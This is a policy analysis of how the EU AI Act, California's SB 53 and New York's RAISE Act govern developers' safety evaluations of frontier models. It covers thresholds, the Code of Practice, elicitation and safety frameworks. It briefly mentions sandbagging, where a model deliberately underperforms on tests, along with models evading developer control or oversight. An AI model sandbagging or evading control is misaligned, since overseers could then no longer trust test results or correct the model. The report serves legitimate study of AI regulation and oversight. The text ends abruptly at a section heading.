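# Evaluation duties in the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

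## The three laws and the tests they concern

The EU AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) all impose duties on developers of the most capable AI models. All three laws address the risk that such a model will contribute to large-scale harm, but they differ in what they require of developers. Under all three, much of the evidence about that risk comes from tests that developers run on their own models.

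The EU AI Act sets a standard for the quality of the tests. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a developer (the Act's term is "provider") to evaluate its model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The state of the art is the best established practice at the time, so the standard changes as the field develops.

The state laws contain no standard of that kind. The California statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework describing how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same phrase. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that neither law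 explicitly mandates specific tests, which leaves open how much testing is enough. A developer can therefore break the European law by testing badly, whatever it has promised, while a developer that publicly promises modest tests and runs them appears to comply with the state laws.

### What a model evaluation is

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, including attempts to make it misbehave. Nobody can directly test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so evaluators use sets of tasks that test parts of the work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card (the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests) lists four task sets for biology and chemistry, three of which have "troubleshooting" in their names. The rationale for troubleshooting tasks is that a would-be attacker can find a written laboratory protocol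 far more easily than they can acquire the skill to fix it when it fails.

Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. A model may fail a question at first and answer it after a better prompt. Safeguards can also block answers that the model could otherwise give. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the filter on biological content switched off. With the filter on, a low score might have reflected the filter rather than the model's ability.

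The test score then needs a point of comparison. On SecureBio's sets of expert-level biology questions, GPT-5.5 scored higher than all the human experts in the comparison. On agentic tasks, in which a model works through a job instead of answering questions, SecureBio judged GPT-5.5's performance strong but less conclusive.

Last, the developer needs a threshold, the level at which a test result changes what the developer does. In a passage from a 2025 system card, preserved by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, OpenAI defined "High" capability in biology as meaning that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it lacked definitive evidence that its model had reached that level and was taking a precautionary approach. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated all three models in a new family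 as High in biological and chemical risk and in cybersecurity. Someone has to judge whether a score means that a model has reached this sort of threshold, because a model may beat every expert on a question set and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory.

Other evaluations measure what a model tends to do when its safeguards are on. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, evaluators gave the largest model of that family a mix of benign, dual-use and high-risk biological prompts. It refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models, and responded correctly to 99% of the safe ones. Readers of a developer's results have to know which kind of test produced them, because a high refusal rate on dangerous prompts is reassuring but a high score on the question sets is cause for concern.

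### Which models the laws cover

All three laws first sort models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU Act's threshold is 10^25 operations. Above it, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and is therefore a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (systemic-risk model for short). The evaluation duty applies only to these models. Under *Article 51*, the European Commission may also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific advisers. This second route exists because computation is a rough proxy. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model below the threshold may still pose systemic risks, for example through its reach or the software that others build around it.

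According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notice, the developer may argue that the duties should not apply because its model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Each decision requires comparing the model with the most advanced ones at the time, so even determining which models the EU rules cover takes some technical judgement. The Commission must also change the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

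The two state laws set a computing threshold ten times higher than the EU's. They define a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one with broad training data and a wide range of uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers must write and follow a safety framework. Smaller ones have lighter duties, including publishing a short report with each new model.

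The RAISE Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. SB 53 has neither limit. The original version of the RAISE Act differed more from SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), it combined the threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million.

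Two hypothetical cases show how much the thresholds differ. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls under the European evaluation duty but under neither state law. A start-up with $200 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sells it in the EU has the full set of European duties, because the EU AI Act has no revenue test for them. The same start-up needs no safety framework in California or New York.

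The state thresholds are easier to apply because they depend on two numbers and don't require anyone to rank the model against its rivals. Outsiders may still struggle to check the first number, because only the developer knows it for certain. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to aim for definitions that parties other than the developer can verify.

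The state laws reach further than the EU Act in expressly covering risks from a developer's internal use of its models. The EU definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. However, the Commission interprets "placing on the market" to include some internal use, such as in a process essential to a service for others.

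### Systemic risk and catastrophic risk

The laws also differ in the harm that a test should look for. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", from the model to the products that other companies build on it. The definition doesn't specify a number of victims or a sum of money. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples including cyberattacks, models that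 escape human control, manipulation of people, threats to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

"Catastrophic risk", which SB 53 and the RAISE Act define in the same words, is much narrower. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes:

- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people;
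- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model did one of three things: gave "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a human had done it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage to property.

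Among other exceptions, the state definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that anyone can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A test in which a model recites textbook microbiology therefore shows little about risk in this legal sense. Troubleshooting tasks are more relevant because they test whether a model can give help that a textbook does not.

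The biological-weapon test is therefore relevant to all three laws. A test of whether a model can manipulate voters, or discriminates against job applicants, would matter under the EU Act but have no obvious place under the other two. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison from a Washington think tank, concludes that no current US state law covers as many models, risks or kinds of harm as the EU regime. That breadth makes the tests harder to judge, because methods for measuring how much a model helps someone work with a pathogen are of no use for measuring a threat to fundamental rights.

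Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the European definition is too narrow because it is tied to the most advanced models. They point out that ordinary models can also do widespread damage through manipulation, discrimination and false output. A threshold based on training operations may miss a small system inside critical infrastructure while catching a huge model that few institutions use. The Commission's power to designate models partly answers this objection, but Hacker and colleagues reply that the designation criteria are also tied to the most advanced models. Their objection is strong against the definition as a theory of systemic risk, but weaker against the evaluation duty, which has to apply to particular models for a developer to be able to carry it out.

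### When the duties apply

The European duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the chapter on these models took effect on the first date without Article 101, which covers fines for their developers. In the intervening year, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. Most of the relevant developers had signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that they can use to show they meet the Act's duties. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the dialogues as the AI Office's "first tool of choice" even now that the enforcement powers apply.

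*Article 111* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives developers until August 2, 2027 to bring general-purpose models they placed on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change these dates.

California's SB 53 came next. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

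New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Hochul had bargained with lawmakers for changes, and she signed the amendment containing them on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced most of the original text with California's wording and set the law to take effect on January 1, 2027, so its duties do not yet apply as of December 2026.

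| | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core duty | Evaluate models to the state of the art | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Models | Above 10^25 training operations (a presumption), or by Commission designation | Above 10^26 training operations | Above 10^26 training operations, with a link to New York |
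| Revenue test | None | Heavier duties above $500 million | Heavier duties above $500 million |
| Harm | Systemic risk, with no figure for the harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Same as California |
| Duties apply from | August 2, 2025 (older models: August 2, 2027) | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Enforcement from | August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

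### Evaluation capacity

A law about tests does little good if nobody outside the company can tell a good test from a poor one. Evaluation capacity is the staff, expertise, computing power and model access that a body needs to test a model or to judge someone else's test. When SecureBio spent a week testing GPT-5.5, it needed unreleased versions of the model and a way around its filter, which only OpenAI could provide, as well as suitable tasks and human experts' scores for comparison. Judging a test takes less equipment but much of the same knowledge. An official who reads that a model failed a virology test has to be able to ask whether the model lacked the ability or the testers failed to elicit it.

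Enforcing the European standard appears to require a good deal of this capacity. To find that a developer's evaluation fell short of the state of the art, the AI Office must know what the state of the art was at the time, and perhaps run a better test itself. Enforcing the state laws appears to require less, since a lawyer can recognise a missing document, or a promised test that never took place, as a breach.

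That advantage may be smaller than it looks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, argues that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. A developer can also make promises in its framework that only an expert can check. If it promises to test its models "rigorously", a dispute over whether it did so is again a technical one, handled by a state office instead of by regulators in Brussels. It is therefore unclear which approach relies less on the regulator's own evaluation capacity. The answer depends on what each law requires in detail, what powers and staff are available to enforce it, and how far outsiders can supply the expertise that a regulator lacks.

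## The European duty to evaluate models to the state of the art

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on against cyberattack. The evaluation duty, in paragraph 1(a), is a single sentence that specifies no tests, pass mark or schedule. Developers have to interpret its general wording, and most of the leading ones rely on the Code of Practice to do so.

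### The wording of the duty

Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools". A protocol is the test procedure, including which prompts the model receives, how many attempts it gets and how graders score its answers. A tool might be a question set or a simulated computer network for the model to attack. The word "standardised" suggests that developers should not invent a private procedure for each model, since nobody could then compare the results.

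However, few standardised procedures exist. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, describe AI evaluation as fragmented. Evaluators judge a language model by its answers but must judge an agent by the whole series of actions it takes. Even on a multiple-choice test, a model's score can depend on whether evaluators have it write out an answer or measure the probability it assigns to each option. Raza and colleagues add that governance frameworks and international standards typically do not prescribe a common set of metrics for all these systems. The Act therefore requires standardised methods that the field has not yet agreed on. This requirement probably obliges a developer to use a recognised method where one exists, and otherwise to document its own method well enough for someone else to repeat it.

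The sentence also expressly includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", in which people or other AI models try to make the model misbehave, for example with jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safeguards). A developer would break this part of the duty if it ran only question sets, however good, or if it staged attacks without recording them. The Act doesn't specify how skilled the attackers must be, how long they must keep trying or whether they may work for the developer. However, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2504080025*, a comment on a draft of the Code in the German parliament's lobby register, points out that Recital 114 of the Act allows either internal or external testing.

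Finally, the testing must aim at "identifying and mitigating systemic risks", so tests of whether a chatbot is polite or good at arithmetic do not count. The word "mitigating" implies that developers should act on the results. A developer that finds a serious weakness and only files the report has arguably not met this requirement.

### Who decides what the state of the art is

The Act does not define the "state of the art" that protocols and tools must reflect. The glossary of the Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". This is a higher bar than the term's ordinary meaning of best established practice. The glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of systemic-risk models accept as the best at a given time.

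If the state of the art is only what good developers usually do, a developer can defend a weak test by showing that its competitors run the same one. Under the Code's definition that defence fails, and a better method from a university or a government institute could raise the standard before any developer has adopted it. But the Code is voluntary, so its definition does not bind a court, and a developer that has not signed can argue for the ordinary meaning.

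The developer chooses the tests, so it is the first to decide whether they are state of the art. A developer that has signed the Code must keep a justification for relying on a particular state-of-the-art method and give it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office then forms its own view. The Commission can publish guidelines on the Act, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models acknowledge this.

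The Court is unlikely to want to choose between two virology tests. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain that EU regulators have some discretion over complex technical assessments that a court would be no better placed to make. The group, which includes several AI Office staff writing in a personal capacity, cites a 1991 judgment in which the Court held that the Commission must have a "power of appraisal" in procedures involving complex technical evaluations. They discuss whether a regulator's demands are proportionate, but the same reasoning would probably extend to what counts as the state of the art. If so, the AI Office's opinion will usually prevail, provided it can give good technical reasons.

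### The linked duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk

Paragraph 1(b) requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". The risks may come from the development of a model, its placing on the market or its use. This duty is wider than the duty to evaluate, because a test result is only one part of a risk assessment. For example, two models with the same score on a biology test pose different risks if one developer offers its model through a service that it monitors, while the other lets anyone download the model and strip out its safeguards.

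The Act does not state how much risk may remain after mitigation, so it is unclear when a developer has mitigated enough. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major regulatory framework defines "acceptable risk" in measurable terms or specifies how to verify technically that a developer has met such a threshold. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act "institutionalises" uncertainty about systemic risk instead of resolving it.

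Part of the difficulty is the concept of systemic risk itself. Hacker and colleagues cite work on a "convergence problem" in EU digital regulation, where computer scientists, social scientists and risk engineers can each model a systemic risk by legitimate methods and still get incompatible results. Nobody has a principled way to reconcile them. The Code of Practice does not solve this problem, but has each developer set its own criteria for acceptable risk, justify them and show that its model meets them.

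### From safety framework to model report

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The Code has three chapters, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter concerns Article 55. It contains ten commitments and breaks most of them down into more detailed "measures".

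A developer begins by writing a safety framework that describes how it will assess and mitigate systemic risks, who in the company is responsible, and what level of risk it will accept. The framework also sets the points during a model's development at which the developer will run quick, lighter tests. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of its models has reached, which gives the AI Office some advance warning.

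For each model, the developer then identifies the risks. Four are always on the list:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people making high-stakes decisions.

The developer must also look for any other risks that fit the Act's definition of systemic risk. For every risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. In one scenario, a novice might use the model to find out why a cell culture keeps dying.

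The developer next analyses each risk. It gathers evidence that does not depend on the model, such as past incidents and expert interviews, and evaluates the model itself. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include question sets, practical tasks, adversarial testing and human uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to find behaviour that nobody expected. The developer then estimates the probability and severity of the harm, either as a number or in words such as "moderate".

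The developer compares the results with its own acceptance criteria. For the four compulsory risks, these criteria must be measurable tiers that refer to what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. OpenAI's "High" level of biological capability is the kind of tier the Code describes. Since OpenAI treats its GPT-5.6 models as High, it would need at least one tier above that. The developer must also leave a safety margin in case its tests understate the model's abilities, the model improves later or someone bypasses the safeguards.

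A developer may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, before going further, it must take measures such as withholding the model or adding safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. This is a real stopping rule, although the developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk. The main check against lenient criteria is that the developer must justify in its framework why a model that meets them is safe enough.

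The developer must put all of this in a model report for the AI Office. It has to explain why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The report must include all the evaluation results needed to understand the risks, an account of how the developer elicited the model's abilities, and comparisons with human scores where they exist. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A score of zero could mean that the model lacked the ability, refused to answer or ran into a software bug, and a reader can often tell which from the samples.

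The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

| Step | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|
| Approve the safety framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before placing it on the market |
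| Give the AI Office the framework | Within five business days of approving it |
| Give the AI Office the model report | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith |
| Review the framework | Within 12 months of placing the model on the market, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework or the developer's adherence to it |
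| Update the model report | At least every six months for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions, and sooner if something undermines the case that the risks are acceptable |

A developer can skip some of these steps, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model must not create materially different risk scenarios or score higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. This saves developers from repeating work on minor models. One weakness is that a model can serve as the reference without having gone through the full process if it was on the market before the Code came out, the developer knows enough about it, and the developer has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

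### The Code's requirements for evaluations

Appendix 3 of the chapter gives the detail that Article 55 lacks. It applies to the full assessment before a model goes on the market and to repeat assessments after important changes, but not to the lighter tests during development.

Evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate within the test. Evaluators can support it by using large samples, repeating runs and keeping the test questions out of the model's training data. External validity means the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. For instance, a model that finds a flaw in 50 lines of code may not find one in a program of a million lines. An evaluation is reproducible if other researchers get consistent results using the same data, code and conditions. Publishing a test makes it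 easier to reproduce, but the questions can then leak into training data, so the Code allows developers to share the material securely with the AI Office instead.

The rules on elicitation are among the most demanding. Developers must use "at least state-of-the-art" techniques to reduce the risk that a test understates what the model can do, including the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. At a minimum, evaluators must match what the people in the misuse scenario could do. If a criminal group could retrain the model or connect it to hacking software, the evaluators must do the same. They must also match the way customers will use the model, including its access to tools.

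The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practices of eight developers with this rule. The practices it records include flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in cybersecurity tests, and "pass@5" scores, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. An attacker who can check whether an answer works can also keep trying, so a single-attempt score would understate the risk from that kind of threat.

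Developers must also evaluate a model's safeguards, and more thoroughly the more they rely on them. A developer that considers a model acceptable only because a filter blocks dangerous answers has to test the filter against jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model.

Under the Code, evaluation teams also need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question. The Code suggests qualifications such as a PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. The teams must have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. They need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to its written reasoning and internal activity. In most cases, independent external evaluators must also test the model, with adequate access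 and time.

For most risks and methods, the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period. SecureBio had access to the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for about a week, which suggests that outside evaluators can get much less time than the Code's drafters considered normal. OpenAI, which has signed the Code, may not have broken it, because the 20 days are only an example and experienced evaluators with ready-made tests may need less.

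### Signing the Code, or complying without it

Article 55(2) gives developers three ways to show that they meet their duties. They may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists, comply with that standard once it does, or "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", so the Commission has to assume it complies with the duties the standard covers. Article 55 does not give this presumption to developers that follow a code.

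Signing the Code still has a practical legal effect. The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. For developers that sign it, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow it. A signatory can therefore argue about the chapter's detailed measures instead of the wording of Article 55 alone. But the vague standard remains, because the chapter repeatedly requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art".

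A developer that does not sign the Code has the same duties under the Act. It must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy Article 55, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code. Non-signatories may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about what they do. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories are expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

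On September 9, 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. The total is a poor measure of how many developers follow the evaluation rules, because the safety chapter is relevant only to the few that make the most advanced models.

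The AI Office's treatment of Meta, which has not signed the Code, will show how much signing is worth. Christoph (2026) argues in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that if the Office visibly treats non-signatories more strictly, Meta and others will have a concrete reason to join. If it does not, signatories may wonder why they accepted such detailed commitments. They can withdraw at any time. When the Code changes, the Commission will invite them to sign the new version, so they can apparently decline an update.

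### Where harmonised standards stand

No harmonised standard for Article 55 exists yet. Article 40 of the EU AI Act provides a presumption of conformity for general-purpose models that meet a harmonised standard, but only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and a reference to it has appeared in the EU's Official Journal.

The standards now in preparation concern a different part of the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* explains that the Commission's initial request covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and that the Commission may request standards for other parts later. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) describes the same scope.

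Even the standards already being drafted are late. In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts was to finish six of the most delayed drafts. A standard for testing frontier models would probably take longer, since the methods are newer and change faster. The Code will therefore remain the main guide to Article 55 for some time, although the Act treats codes as a stopgap.

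### The argument over a moving standard

The main objection to the European duty is that nobody can say in advance exactly what it requires. A developer cannot be sure that its evaluation reflects the state of the art until the AI Office, or eventually a court, agrees. The standard can also change after a model has gone on sale, so an evaluation that was adequate at release may not remain adequate. Under the Code, a developer must update its model report if new developments materially improve evaluation methods or show that its earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

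This kind of uncertainty costs money, and it usually hurts small companies most. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned the EU not to repeat its experience with the General Data Protection Regulation, its main privacy law, where a lack of legal clarity and the resulting compliance costs "disproportionately undermined" small and medium-sized businesses. The comparison is weaker for Article 55 at present. In a statement published with the chapter, the experts who led its drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 developers would have these duties, and most of the best-known ones can afford lawyers. The experts also cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold or exempts weaker models, this objection about small companies will become stronger as smaller developers' models pass it.

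The standard may also be hard to enforce. If the Commission tried to penalise a developer for a poor evaluation, the developer could call its own experts, who might honestly disagree with the Commission's because the field is young. The comment in the German lobby register calls the science and standards of AI evaluation "nascent". It argued against compulsory outside testing, so it was not neutral, but Mougan and colleagues also find that regulators have no settled method for deciding when requiring an evaluation is proportionate.

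Another obstacle is that the evidence comes from the developers. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They support full enforcement and want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. A fixed list of tests would not remove this problem, since developers could misreport those results too.

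The reply to this objection is that a fixed list would soon be useless. Mougan and colleagues explain that once models score near the top of a test, it is "saturated" and gives little information, because it can no longer detect improvement. A test that every model fails has the same defect. On SecureBio's biology questions, GPT-5.5 has already outscored every human expert in the comparison. If a law required developers to report whether their models could match those experts on the questions, the answer would now be yes for every model at least as good as GPT-5.5, however much or little it could help in a laboratory. Developers could also train their models to do well, or badly, on tests they knew in advance.

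Legislation is too slow to keep such a list current. Christoph records that the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it became law in July 2026. That is fast for EU legislation, yet developers released several generations of models in the meantime. The delays at CEN and CENELEC suggest that formal standards are no quicker.

This reply is decisive against a list written into the Act itself, but there are intermediate options. The AI Office could publish a list of tests it currently considers adequate and revise it every few months, with developers free to use something better. The experts who drafted the chapter recommended steps in this direction, including regular reviews of the Code, for example every two years, emergency updates in rare cases, and continuous guidance from the AI Office on how to comply as the field develops. The Commission has committed to a review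 at least every two years, but the field changes quickly in that time, so the guidance matters more than the formal reviews.

Mougan and colleagues propose a method that could make the AI Office's judgements more predictable. They start from the EU principle of proportionality, under which a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. A suitable test is realistic, sensitive to changes in ability, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. A test is necessary only if no other test gives at least as much information at a lower burden. The tests that meet this condition form a curve, from low-burden tests that give little information to high-burden tests that give more. Balancing information against burden means choosing a point on this curve.

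They illustrate the method with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval shows the model specific sections of code in which researchers have planted a flaw. It is cheap, and a model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in the real world, but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench more closely matches the conditions security experts work in, but requires setting up several computer systems. CyberGym covers more flaws, of more kinds, which makes its results statistically stronger, but it appears to be the most expensive of the three. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval first, and the other two only if there were signs of higher risk.

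On this approach, a test can be state of the art without being the most elaborate one available. The Code similarly lets a signatory use a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer with a weak model can therefore know fairly well what it has to do. The duty is least certain for the strongest models, where cheap tests no longer rule out risks and the regulator must decide how much further testing is worth the burden. Mougan and colleagues accept that this decision requires a "scientifically grounded normative judgment", and that researchers still have to work out how to measure both the information a test provides and the burden it imposes.

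The objection therefore holds for close cases but is weaker for obvious failures. A developer that did no adversarial testing, or measured dangerous abilities only with the safeguards switched on, would fall short on any plausible reading of the state of the art. It is much harder to show that a developer should have allowed 50 attempts at a task instead of five, or retrained the model before testing it. These choices can determine whether a model appears to cross a risk threshold. To challenge them, the AI Office needs people who could have designed the test themselves.

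## The California and New York duties to publish a safety framework and follow it

California and New York let each large frontier developer set its own standard for tests in its safety framework, rather than judging tests against the state of the art. Further duties cover transparency reports, incidents, false statements and, in California, whistleblowers, but none sets a minimum quality for tests.

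The main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the enacted text of SB 53, rest on five verbs:

| Verb | Who has the duty | What it applies to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe | Large frontier developers | The developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds and mitigations | Which tests to run, and how well |
| Publish | Large frontier developers (framework); all frontier developers (transparency report) | The framework, and a report with each new model | How much detail to give about each test |
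| Comply | Large frontier developers | The developer's own framework | Whether the framework promises enough |
| Transmit | Large frontier developers | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | What an assessment must consist of |
| Report | All frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Alarming test results, which are not incidents in themselves |

### What a framework must describe

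A safety framework, which SB 53 calls a "frontier AI framework", must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. Five of them bear directly on evaluation:

- defining and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applying mitigations based on the results;
- reviewing the assessments and mitigations before deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
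- using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations;
- assessing and managing risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The other five are the use of outside standards and best practices, updates to the framework, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the response to incidents, and internal governance.

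The approach a developer describes does not have to be a good one. The developer apparently needs some thresholds, because it must explain how it defines and assesses them, but it can set them at any level. It could probably also write that it brings in outside testers when it considers them useful, which would let it use them rarely.

The clause on standards comes closest to a rule about quality. It requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A developer that ignored a well-known standard would have trouble writing that description. But the clause doesn't specify which standards count or how many to adopt, and there are few recognised standards for testing frontier models.

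### The duty to follow the framework

A large frontier developer must also "implement" and "comply with" its framework, a duty that separates the law from the voluntary policies that preceded it. Failure to comply carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and the state does not have to show that anyone was harmed or that the model was dangerous.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a virology troubleshooting test before every release, with the model's safeguards switched off. Skipping the test once breaks the law, even if the model turns out to be incapable of helping with virology. The developer would have complied if it had promised only a multiple-choice quiz and run it, even if virologists considered the quiz worthless.

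Developers can also change their promises. They must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. SB 53 does not require anyone to approve the change, and the new version may be weaker than the old one. The statute does not clearly settle whether a developer may drop a test, release a model without it and publish the change three weeks later. The Attorney General could argue that the published version was binding until the new one replaced it.

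### Transparency reports and internal use

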